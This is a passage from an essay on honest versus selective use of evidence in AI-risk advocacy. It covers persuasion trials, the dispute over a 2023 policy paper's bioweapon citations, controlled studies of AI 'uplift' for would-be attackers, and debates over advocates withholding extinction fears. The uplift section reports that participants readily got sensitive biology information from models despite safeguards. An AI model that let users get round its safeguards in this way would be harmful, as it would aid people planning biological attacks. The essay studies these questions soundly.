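Kerr's group then tested, in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), whether readers trust a message more when it is written to inform them than when it is written to persuade them. The first of the two trials took place in April 2021, before Britain had offered the vaccine to most people under 50. It had 2,928 participants and, according to The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in health and development communication, used three versions of a text.

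The persuasive version came from the National Health Service website and called the vaccines simply safe and effective. The balanced version presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave figures for efficacy and side effects, said what scientists were unsure of, and corrected misunderstandings readers might have. A third version added one sentence to the persuasive text for each of these features. Readers found the persuasive and balanced versions about equally trustworthy, and were equally likely to say they would have the vaccine after reading either one.

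The second trial gave 1,034 people similar texts about building a new nuclear power station in Britain. Here, readers of the balanced text rated both the information and the people behind it as significantly more trustworthy, but readers of the persuasive text supported nuclear power significantly more strongly.

This is probably the most awkward result in the literature for the researcher. A nuclear power station is a question of public policy, as limits on AI models are, and the one-sided text won more support for it. The trial is evidence against the claim that honesty always makes a message more persuasive. One possible explanation is that by April 2021 people had heard about vaccines every day for months and had made up their minds, while few had thought much about nuclear power lately, so its drawbacks were news to them. If so, the staffer who knows about AI and viruses only from the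 newspapers is in much the same position as the people who read about nuclear power.

In both trials, people who began neutral or opposed consistently found the balanced text more trustworthy, though only slightly so in the vaccine trial, according to the summary from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Balance adds little to a message for people who already agree. The researcher doesn't know which staffer will open her submission, but she most needs to persuade the sceptical ones. Kerr's group also acknowledges that balance takes more words and can make a text harder to follow, and select committees want short submissions.

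Participants in these trials read one text and answered questions, without later hearing from an opponent what the persuasive version had left out. An old experiment suggests that hearing from an opponent could change the outcome. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis reported playing American students a recorded talk which argued that the Soviet Union was years away from making atomic bombs in large numbers. Some heard only the arguments for this, and others also heard the arguments against it. The two versions worked about equally well at first. A week later, half of the students heard someone argue the opposite. Among these students, most who had heard both sides kept the original view, while most who had heard only one side gave it up.

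That is one small study from the early Cold War, and it should not carry much weight alone. But it fits the situation of a writer whose opponents can search the literature. A one-sided submission may lose the support it won once an AI company's lobbyist mentions the trial.

### People who felt that officials had left things out

Between December 2022 and February 2023, Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 763 German residents who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Of these, 34.7% said that the way politicians and scientists had communicated during the pandemic had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Another 11.8% said they had become more open to vaccines, and the rest reported no change.

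Of those who had become more sceptical, 91.3% had found the communication incomprehensible, compared with 25.6% of those who had become more open. Their two most common complaints were that claims had not matched reality, and that many vaccinated people caught the virus after officials had announced 90% effectiveness. In the more sceptical group, 61.1% thought that information had been missing, compared with a little over a third in the other two groups. Of all respondents who thought so, 42.1% said they had most missed detailed figures on side effects, which was the most common answer.

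This does not prove that omissions caused the scepticism. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have turned against vaccines have a reason to remember the campaign for them as poor. But the complaints are specific, and a campaigner could have addressed the one about side effects with a table like the one Kerr's team used.

The same survey suggests that readers may not recognise candour when they see it. Wegwarth's team showed participants four messages that expressed a vaccine's benefit and harm in different ways, and asked which they trusted most. A vaccine that cuts infections from 10 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000 has a relative benefit of 90% and an absolute benefit of 9 in 1,000. The most transparent message gave both benefits and harms in absolute terms. The one the team called deceptive gave the benefit in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms, so the benefit looked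 large and the harms tiny.

The transparent message was the first choice of 28.3% of participants, and 19.1% chose the deceptive one. A message that gave only the relative benefit and no harms was the first choice of 29.0%, which was not statistically different from the share for the transparent message. About 45% of participants had said information was missing during the pandemic, yet the sample as a whole did not prefer the fullest message to one that left out the harms. The researcher could produce the deceptive format without noticing. If she wrote that AI made novices "four times as accurate" on computer tasks and that the two groups in the laboratory trial differed "by 1.4 percentage points", both statements would be true, but the first finding would look far larger than the second. The absolute gain on the computer tasks was about 12 points.

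Readers' trust in someone who admits uncertainty depends on who the readers are and when they are asked. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range hardly reduced trust. This suggests the researcher would do better to give the range from Hong's pooled analysis than to write that the findings are "highly uncertain".

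Charlotte Dries, who studies how people respond to statements of uncertainty, says in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that when evidence turned out to be wrong, her team's participants trusted a communicator more if that person had explained the uncertainty at the outset. This is close to the position Adams and Fauci were in by April 2020. Dries distinguishes trust, which an audience gives or withholds, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the communicator. She thinks scientists should aim for trustworthiness, since they can't control whether people trust them.

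However, a later paper from her team, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), predicted that people whose beliefs already match the evidence would trust it less when the author admits uncertainty. The title indicates that the effect does depend on prior belief. So a campaigner who adds a caveat is most likely to disappoint her own supporters.

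Officials can also do harm by adding doubt. In 2025 the CDC changed how it talked about vaccines. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an international study which found that wording that stressed uncertainty made people more sceptical of vaccines. Readers evidently react to expressions of doubt, which is a good reason for writers to include the doubts the evidence supports and leave out any it doesn't.

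### Answering the other side

The Covid-19 studies mostly concern vaccines, and people may respond differently to a proposal to regulate AI. Persuasion researchers have studied the general question for decades under the name "message sidedness". A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. A two-sided message is called refutational if it answers the opposing arguments and nonrefutational if it only mentions them.

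Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, pooled the experiments in 1999 and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they rebutted the opposing arguments, and less persuasive when they only mentioned them. His *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports an average correlation of .08 across 42 studies of the first kind, called refutational, and −.05 across 65 studies of the second, called nonrefutational. On topics other than advertising, refutational messages also made their authors seem more credible. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had already reported the same order of persuasiveness across 17 different messages.

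These effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of .08 would mean that the refutational message persuaded about 54% of its readers and the one-sided message about 46%. A correlation of −.05 would mean a five-point gap in favour of the one-sided message.

They are also unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader might face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. Across the 107 studies of sidedness, which had 20,111 participants, the average correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading people was −0.002, the smallest of the 30. That is partly because the gain from refuting objections and the loss from mentioning them without refuting them cancel out.

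The prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study is likely to fall, is more telling. For sidedness it ran from −0.277 to 0.273. In the terms used above, a writer who includes the other side might lose 28 points or gain 27, and the average doesn't indicate which. Specifying the conditions didn't help much. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at one type of message or audience at a time, the intervals still included both gains and losses in 90 of 93 cases.

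If leaving out the other side has no dependable advantage, an advocate has little reason to do it, even if she cares only about winning. The nuclear trial shows that omission can work in a particular case, but she cannot know in advance whether it will work in hers. Giving more evidence for a claim was one of the few choices that consistently helped, with an average correlation of 0.225 and the whole interval above zero. She would probably gain more by adding another good study than by leaving out one that undercuts her case.

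But the advice to refute objections encourages writers to pick weak ones, because those are the easiest to refute. O'Keefe treats refutation as part of responsible argument, and it is when the objection is mistaken, but Hong's trial is not mistaken. The researcher can honestly only point out its limitations and argue that limits on models make sense even if the risk is modest. That answers the trial without refuting it, and it is unclear which of O'Keefe's two groups such a passage belongs in. If the contrary evidence were so strong that no fair answer existed, she could only mention it, and judging by his figures, she would probably lose some support.

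Another reason not to rely too heavily on this literature is that advice about persuasion has a poor record when retested. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues retested three highly cited ways of talking about climate change on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuade anyone (*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*).

### When the reader makes policy

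The participants in these experiments were members of the public who read a short text for a small payment or as part of a survey and had no stake in the answer. A committee's staffer reads for a living, expects people who write in to have an agenda, and may have to defend the conclusion to an MP. He might therefore value a caveat more, because an omission could embarrass him, or he might just want a line he can use and find the caveat a nuisance.

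In an experiment published in the British Journal of Political Science, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 Danish politicians information that either suited or contradicted their views. The politicians interpreted it to fit their existing attitudes, as citizens do. Baekgaard's team had expected more evidence to weaken this tendency, but it strengthened it. Congressional staff similarly told Akerlof and colleagues that they mostly used science to support a position their office already had. For such an office, a paragraph on the laboratory trial may make little difference, because the staff will take whatever fits from the submission.

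Evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (American Economic Review, 2021) found that mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs in response. They valued larger studies more. Towns whose mayors were told that reminder letters to taxpayers had worked elsewhere became about 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Tax reminders are cheap and uncontroversial, so the result shows how officials use evidence when little politics is involved.

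Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested how officials weigh evidence by giving results from evaluations of development programmes to policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The policymakers changed their views more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. A staffer who does the same could read that slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it, and easily conclude that AI gives novices no help at all. If the researcher mentions the trial, she will also have to explain plainly how little a trial of that size could have detected.

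## Open-weight AI and bioweapons: a policy paper and its citations

Others before the researcher have argued for limits on AI by pointing to the danger of home-made viruses. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave biological weapons as one reason for caution about open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. That November a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn checked the paper's citations on biology and concluded in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, that they gave readers "an illusion of evidence". Since then several teams have run the kind of trial that was missing in 2023.

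### What the paper recommended

Seger and her co-authors wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. They argued mainly that a company loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests and fix mistakes. After the weights are published, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the model back. For example, anyone could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Seger and her co-authors accepted that openness had done far more good than harm so far, but they expected some future models to be dangerous enough to reverse that.

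The paper makes five recommendations. Developers and governments should accept that some very capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Developers should rigorously assess the risks before a release, including what others could do by modifying the model. They should also consider safer ways of sharing it, such as staged release or access for approved researchers. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which parts of a model are safe to publish. Finally, governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for instance through liability law, licensing or fines.

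A footnote limits the first recommendation. In it, the authors wrote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and were making no predictions about the next generation. They also conceded in the executive summary that current models arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. Yet on an earlier page they had called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could bring such risks, so a busy reader could come away with either message.

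Seger and colleagues gave biology as one example of an extreme risk, along with cyberattacks and mass manipulation. They wrote that AI might reduce the expertise needed for dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for good or harm. They relied on citations for this claim rather than arguing for it at length, which is normal in a paper that covers so many topics.

### Following the citations

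1a3orn checked whether each source showed that an AI model can tell people something they couldn't easily learn from a search engine or a textbook, and whether it showed that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn pointed out that the main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

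One group of citations was background. Two were papers on AI systems that plan chemistry experiments, but human specialists had built much of their expertise into those systems, in one case by giving the model 17 purpose-made tools. Another was the chair's statement from a biosecurity meeting, which mostly cited official documents. 1a3orn discussed these only briefly because none bore directly on whether a chatbot helps a would-be terrorist.

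Other citations were to the companies that make the models. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 to support the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. 1a3orn found that the compounds were "publicly available online", which if anything suggests that a search engine would have been enough. A commenter who read the longer passage thought Seger and colleagues had represented it fairly.

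The strongest source cited was a statement by Anthropic, whose biosecurity consultants had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but could become serious within two to three years. Seger and colleagues included that caveat, quoting the phrase "likely small today". 1a3orn accepted that the statement was "more than zero evidence" but objected that Anthropic had published a conclusion without the data. Without the data, nobody outside the company could check how small the effect was.

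That left two scientific papers. In one, an overview of how AI might help people misuse biology, the author speculated about several dangers but left open whether people learn such things any better from language models than from search engines. He called the risks "still largely speculative". Seger and colleagues cited him for the statement that highly capable models could make it easier for non-experts to get hold of known biological weapons, but left out his other caveats.

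The other paper described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The team wrote that the results "suggest that LLMs will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". But no group tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much easier, if at all, chatbots made it.

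Many of the other sources rested on this exercise. Seger and colleagues cited it twice, and so did the overview and the meeting's statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited it in its survey of catastrophic risks. A reader counting references could have thought that several teams had reached the same finding, but these citations all referred to one exercise with about ten students.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, the journal Science ran a story on the students' exercise, and the wave of coverage that followed helped bring the subject to senior policymakers' attention. By November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons, and President Biden had ordered officials to study the risk. OpenAI had also published its own concerns,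 so the exercise was only one cause of this attention.

While 1a3orn was writing, a team at SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose staff had worked on the MIT exercise, released a similar experiment with an open-weight model. The participants knew some biology and could use both the web and the model, but there was again no comparison group without AI. After critics objected, the team posted a revised version, which now said that extra training on virology papers had made no real difference to the model. 1a3orn could find no experiment in the paper that would have shown this.

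### A neglected paper and a charge against the funders

1a3orn had also found opposing evidence in a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford. The researcher argued that turning a biological agent into a working weapon is much harder than learning how to make the agent. If so, a model that supplies only knowledge removes little of the difficulty. 1a3orn found no mention of the paper on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or even the institute's own website, and thought this was strange given how worried people there were about the danger.

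In their passage on biological weapons, Seger and colleagues do not discuss the argument. Nothing suggests that they knew of the paper and buried it, so this doesn't count as strategic omission, which is deliberate. But omission of this kind may be harder to prevent, because when nobody in a field discusses an inconvenient argument, people can leave it out without deciding to.

1a3orn's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, was "burning the epistemic commons", the findings, citations and trust that everyone in a field relies on, by paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the truth was. Most of the relevant papers came from people or groups that had received grants from the foundation. 1a3orn put its support at no less than $5 million for GovAI and $4 million for the Center for AI Safety, and about $1.4 million for SecureBio.

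1a3orn suggested that perhaps the funder was curious, the researchers unluckily left out a control group, and policy writers then cited tentative papers too confidently. More cynically, perhaps the funder got the footnotes it wanted for a ban it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie somewhere between. One commenter thought people who worked on AI regarded biology as outside their field and accepted headline results without looking into them, and admitted to having done this too.

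### The replies

Several readers objected that 1a3orn had described the paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, although its authors had written about future models and had said in the footnote that they did not consider existing ones too risky. 1a3orn's post had also left out an important qualification, then, and 1a3orn agreed that it should have paid more attention to the difference between existing and future models.

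But 1a3orn did not think the footnote settled much. Taken literally, it commits the authors only to the view that developers shouldn't release a model if the risks outweigh the benefits, which nobody disputes. 1a3orn also asked why they were urging governments to start work on the next generation of models if they were really making no predictions about it. A reasonable answer is that governments often prepare for dangers they aren't sure will arrive, especially ones they can't reverse. Seger and colleagues could have relied on that argument without suggesting that experiments supported them.

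A co-author of the SecureBio experiment went further, agreeing that without a search-engine group the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team had discussed adding such a group and decided against it. The co-author still thought future models would increase the risk significantly, because a language model is more like a cheap tutor who can answer a beginner's questions than like a library. The co-author also asked whether the sceptics would bet that AI would have roughly no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

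One of the GovAI authors said the criticism of the biology literature and of how strongly the paper had put its case was valid and "very valuable". Another reader thought the experimenters could have done without a control group if they had included a limitations section that proposed a follow-up with one.

The charge about funding held up less well. Commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researcher had written the neglected paper. It had also funded a paper arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at an organisation with Open Philanthropy money could recall almost no case of the foundation asking for particular work. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy funds only one answer, though a foundation can still shape a field just by choosing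 worried people to support.

A SecureBio employee pointed out that people who study biological weapons withhold some of their evidence because publishing it might help someone build one. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence it does show, and should invite critics it trusts to test its reasoning. A staffer reading a submission can't tell withheld evidence from evidence that doesn't exist. Secrecy may explain why a paper cites little evidence, but it doesn't justify making that evidence look stronger than it is.

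### What the controlled trials found

RAND, an American research institute, was already preparing a trial that included the missing comparison. It asked small teams to plan a fictional biological attack, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Every team had internet access, and RAND randomly chose which teams could also use a language model.

1a3orn read RAND's plan for the trial before any results came out and distrusted it. The rules barred the teams from using printed textbooks, which the models had probably absorbed in training, so the teams with AI would have an advantage. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million, and RAND's president sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. All this might have biased the trial towards finding a danger. RAND nevertheless reported in 2024 that the teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans than the teams without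 it.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) said the trial had 45 participants and discussed it alongside others. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about current models, and that even a well-informed attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

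Several of the people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere or Mistral, companies that build AI models and have an interest in light rules. But they also included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had taken opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based AI policy. The paper does overstate the results in the caption to its comparison of studies, which reports a non-significant increase in every trial with an internet-only group, although its own entry for Anthropic's trial describes the significance as unclear.

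A non-significant result from a small trial is also weak evidence that AI makes no difference. RAND's trial had only 15 teams. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report its p-value as 0.64 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time if AI had no effect. They also note that RAND tested models from the summer of 2023.

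Their own study, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, was much larger. It had 527 people with a little relevant education plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. AI helped least with biological weapons, and the team confirmed a material benefit only for radiological ones. The team then added safeguards and retested the model.

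The team counted a benefit as "material" only if AI produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of a score's range, both for people who planned from scratch and for people who revised. A modest benefit would not have met this strict definition. Amazon was also judging its own product, though a company trying to hide bad news would be unlikely to have published the radiological result.

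Tests on computer-based tasks have produced much larger effects. SecureBio, which had left out the comparison group in 2023, included one in its study with the company Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researcher wants to cite this study for its fourfold gain in accuracy. On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

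Before their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues surveyed specialists and practised forecasters, who expected about 12% of novices to finish the core steps with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the respondents had overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. The group with AI did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, which is consistent with a modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

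These results don't necessarily contradict one another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work, because they measure different things. A model can help someone answer a hard biology question without helping them keep cells alive for three weeks.

Developers of open-weight models have to consider this danger too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open model, has a section on biological weapons in its safety chapter. A company releasing an open model could compare it with search engines or with an open model that is already available. An existing open model is a sensible baseline for deciding whether the release would add to the danger, since an attacker could already download the existing one. But if each company compares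 its model only with the last one released, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing, which a comparison with search engines would show.

### Arguments that AI has raised the risk, or will

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a different conclusion from RAND's 2024 trial. They think safety tests place too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. To support this, they discuss a terrorist who taught himself the difficult chemistry for a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, one of them open-weight, and judged the models' instructions accurate enough to guide a motivated person.

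Their paper addresses 1a3orn's second question, whether information is the obstacle, more directly than anything Seger and colleagues cited. But it repeats the old weakness. Even if conversations between researchers and a chatbot show that the chatbot's answers are correct, they can't show that someone without it would have failed, or that a beginner could carry out the instructions. When Hong's team tested beginners in a laboratory, many who had AI still got stuck.

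GovAI returned to the subject in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti considered future AI that could enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could help them plan an attack. He estimated that such AI would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Averaged over many years, that means about 12,000 additional deaths a year.

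The range around Righetti's 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, which includes almost no change. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti also named sceptics, including Peppin's team. The report is clearer than the 2023 paper about what he knows and what he supposes, because the "if" is in the headline claim rather than a footnote.

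The laboratory trial offers a rough check on that threshold. The 95% confidence interval for its main outcome allows for AI making success up to 2.62 times as likely. Since 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, that would be a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. So the trial provides no evidence that models from mid-2025 had crossed a 10-point threshold, but it doesn't quite rule it out. The comparison is loose because most participants were undergraduates and the tasks were separate pieces of the work. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

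### Does later support excuse the earlier citations?

Someone defending the 2023 paper could argue that later events support it. SecureBio ran a proper comparison and found a large benefit on computer tasks. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025 after its own trials found that a new model gave notable help with planning to acquire biological weapons. It had predicted trouble around then in a 2023 statement. Reflection AI's report on its open model covers biological weapons, a type of risk that Seger and colleagues had urged developers to assess.

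That is a partial vindication at best. Trials of written plans have mostly found no clear benefit in biology, and the one large laboratory trial found at most a modest one. But the citations would have been misleading even if every later trial had supported the claim, because readers take a citation to show what support a claim had when it was made. A staffer who read in 2023 that AI could "materially assist" the development of biological weapons, and saw two references after it, would reasonably have assumed that somebody had tested this. Nobody had done so in public with a comparison group. The EPA's conclusion about second-hand smoke also held up, but that didn't make its change of confidence interval good practice.

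By the same standard, Seger and colleagues should be judged on what they could have known when they wrote. They could not have included RAND's trial, because it didn't exist yet, so its result is no reason to call them dishonest. But anyone who read the MIT paper and the overview could see that the MIT study had no search-engine group and that the overview's author had doubts. Seger and colleagues could have added one sentence saying that no published study had yet compared novices using AI with novices using a search engine.

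That sentence would have done little harm to their case. Their argument that nobody can recall an open model does not depend on the students' exercise. Their first recommendation is about future models, and the second, which asks developers for rigorous risk assessments, is more persuasive once readers know that nobody has done the basic experiment. By citing weak studies without comment, they gave a critic an easy target and drew attention away from their better arguments. Even commenters who shared their worries about AI agreed that the research on biology looked biased.

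One commenter disagreed, and thought that governments sometimes have to act on poor evidence and that the SecureBio experiment, despite its flaws, was enough to justify temporary rules. 1a3orn answered that such rules are rarely temporary, and that an experiment is evidence of a danger only if its result would be less likely without the danger. The case for acting early can be a good one, but it rests on how much harm an irreversible mistake could do. An advocate can make that case openly, and citing a study that could not have come out any other way doesn't strengthen it.

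The researcher has less excuse than the 2023 GovAI authors, who had no controlled trials to cite or omit. She has several, with different results. If she cites SecureBio's computer study and omits the laboratory trial, she will be choosing between sound studies by their results. She can't easily dismiss the trial as the work of people who want AI left alone, because one of its senior authors, Righetti, wrote GovAI's report on how AI could make an epidemic more likely.

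## Warnings of AI extinction: choosing messages and withholding beliefs

1a3orn thought the GovAI paper's citations made the danger from AI look better proven than it was. Also in autumn 2023, other critics accused AI safety advocates of hiding how frightened they were, whereas Schneider's bind had tempted scientists to hide their doubts.

The researcher drafting her submission may have the same problem. Suppose she writes about viruses because there are trials to cite, but she worries most that AI systems will one day escape human control and kill everyone. No study shows that this will happen. If she mentions it, the staffer may think she is a crank, and if she doesn't, he will assume that viruses are her main reason for wanting limits on AI.

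### The accusation of lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, posted an essay about their conversations with safety researchers, investors and politicians. The conversations were about halting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. They wrote that too many people said a halt would be ideal but wasn't feasible. These people would instead push for something milder and be "tactical" about the rest, without saying anything false, because they thought politicians who heard an extreme belief would stop taking them seriously.

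Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leaves the listener believing something false. Their main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or pause as its models reach certain capability levels. They said that many people in AI safety praised these policies loudly while privately thinking that a saner world would stop altogether. As a result, they wrote, people often told them they held a minority view. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme position. They also argued that everyone who kept quiet made it harder for the next person to speak.

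Readers can't check how common the hidden view was, since the essay relies mostly on private conversations. The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". The commenter thought hiding a belief can mislead people, and may be dishonest, but isn't what most people mean by a lie. Supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

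That seems right about the word, but it doesn't answer most of the complaint. An advocate for a $15 minimum wage misleads nobody if the public knows she wants a higher one. The safety advocates' listeners apparently didn't know that the advocates wanted more than they asked for, and some concluded that the experts saw an acceptable way to keep building AI.

### A reply from Washington

Soon afterwards Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, discussed the essay with a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. In their published conversation, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, they agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others, but neither liked the talk of lying and cowardice.

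The former employee once held a view similar to Leahy and Alfour's but had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government. They had heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after that person brought up extinction. Other staffers had told them the subject would be poorly received, but gave no specific evidence. It also takes a long time to explain how AI could take over the world and why that supports a particular clause in a bill. The former employee was often tempted to mention the worry briefly and move on to something true and easier to grasp, such as terrorists misusing AI.

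They thought this did harm. It gave people a distorted idea of what the advocates considered important, and the tone was wrong. Someone who says that AI has great potential and great risks, and that governments should balance the two, doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody may die. Officials might then put "catastrophic risk" in a press release without taking a 10% chance of it seriously.

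Habryka accepted that people might skip a long explanation of their beliefs, but he objected when they asked others not to mention those beliefs or their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. He had heard that people in Washington were recruiting fellow members into important policy jobs while asking them to play down how they knew each other. He thought such secrecy had become indefensible after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent backer of the movement and had lobbied Congress. He expected officials who discovered a hidden network to distrust everyone in it and to be very slow to forgive.

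Habryka's example of evasion is less convincing. By his account, a senator who had already mentioned "apocalyptic risks" asked Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka took this as a deliberate attempt to obscure what Matheny believed. But nobody knows, and a witness who declines to invent a probability may just be careful, though Matheny could have added a guess and labelled it as one.

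Both speakers also doubted that Conjecture was in a position to lecture anybody. Habryka said that Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they made diplomacy with the company harder. The former employee had heard a somewhat different account, but agreed that Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. These allegations come from two people with grievances and don't affect whether the essay was right, but they do suggest that its rule is hard to follow.

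### Campaigning about deepfakes

The quarrel resumed in 2026, after Alfour published an essay accusing a group of AI safety organisations of deliberately avoiding talk of extinction. Alfour works with ControlAI, a British group that had campaigned against deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or audio of real people). Habryka replied that this campaign had itself been misleading, because it exaggerated the harm, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and made no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and cared about deepfakes mainly as a way to slow AI down.

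Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He pointed to the claims on its website, for example that anyone can make a deepfake from one photograph or ten seconds of someone's voice, and said the detailed arguments were in a separate report. He argued that most people find sexual deepfakes abhorrent whether or not they have heard of the risk of extinction from AI. He asked Habryka which parts overstated the problem, and complained that Habryka had never sent him the case against the campaign.

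Habryka and Alfour didn't settle the point about statistics. Habryka named no figures in the exchange, and Alfour defended none. Judging whether someone has cherry-picked requires comparing the figures they used with similar ones they left out, as 1a3orn did with the GovAI citations, but nobody made that comparison here.

Bad faith and cherry-picking are separate charges, and a campaign can be guilty of only one. ControlAI could have used only fair statistics about deepfakes while caring mostly about something else. According to Alfour, ControlAI had also talked about extinction at the time, and the deepfake campaign was one of several short ones it had run partly to get its funding going. In his 2026 essay, he argued against running more campaigns of that kind.

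In a related exchange, a practitioner whose organisation explains AI risk to policymakers said that it runs many test sessions with volunteers to find out what confuses them, and tries to state its actual beliefs and uncertainties. The practitioner was happy to discuss "the confusing experimental results that weaken our high level claims" but admitted that "under normal time constraints, I'm not going to lead with that".

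Habryka thought most people who plan their messages so carefully drop the commitment to candour. To guard against this, the practitioner imagined every day that someone was making the same argument against social media, and asked whether it would justify shutting social media down. This check resembles the researcher's, which was to imagine that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had found the opposite result, and it is probably about as fallible.

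Disclosing a weakness without leading with it is much better than hiding it. But a caveat saved for later may come too late, as it did in the Mew case. If the meeting ends before the practitioner raises the caveat, they have in effect omitted it.

### Testing what alarms people

In March 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng attacked campaigners who survey the public to find out which messages turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) wrote that he respected the intellectual honesty of someone who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to groups that promote "whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment". His example was a large study by a British group, which he said had found that warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about AI warfare and environmental damage worked better.

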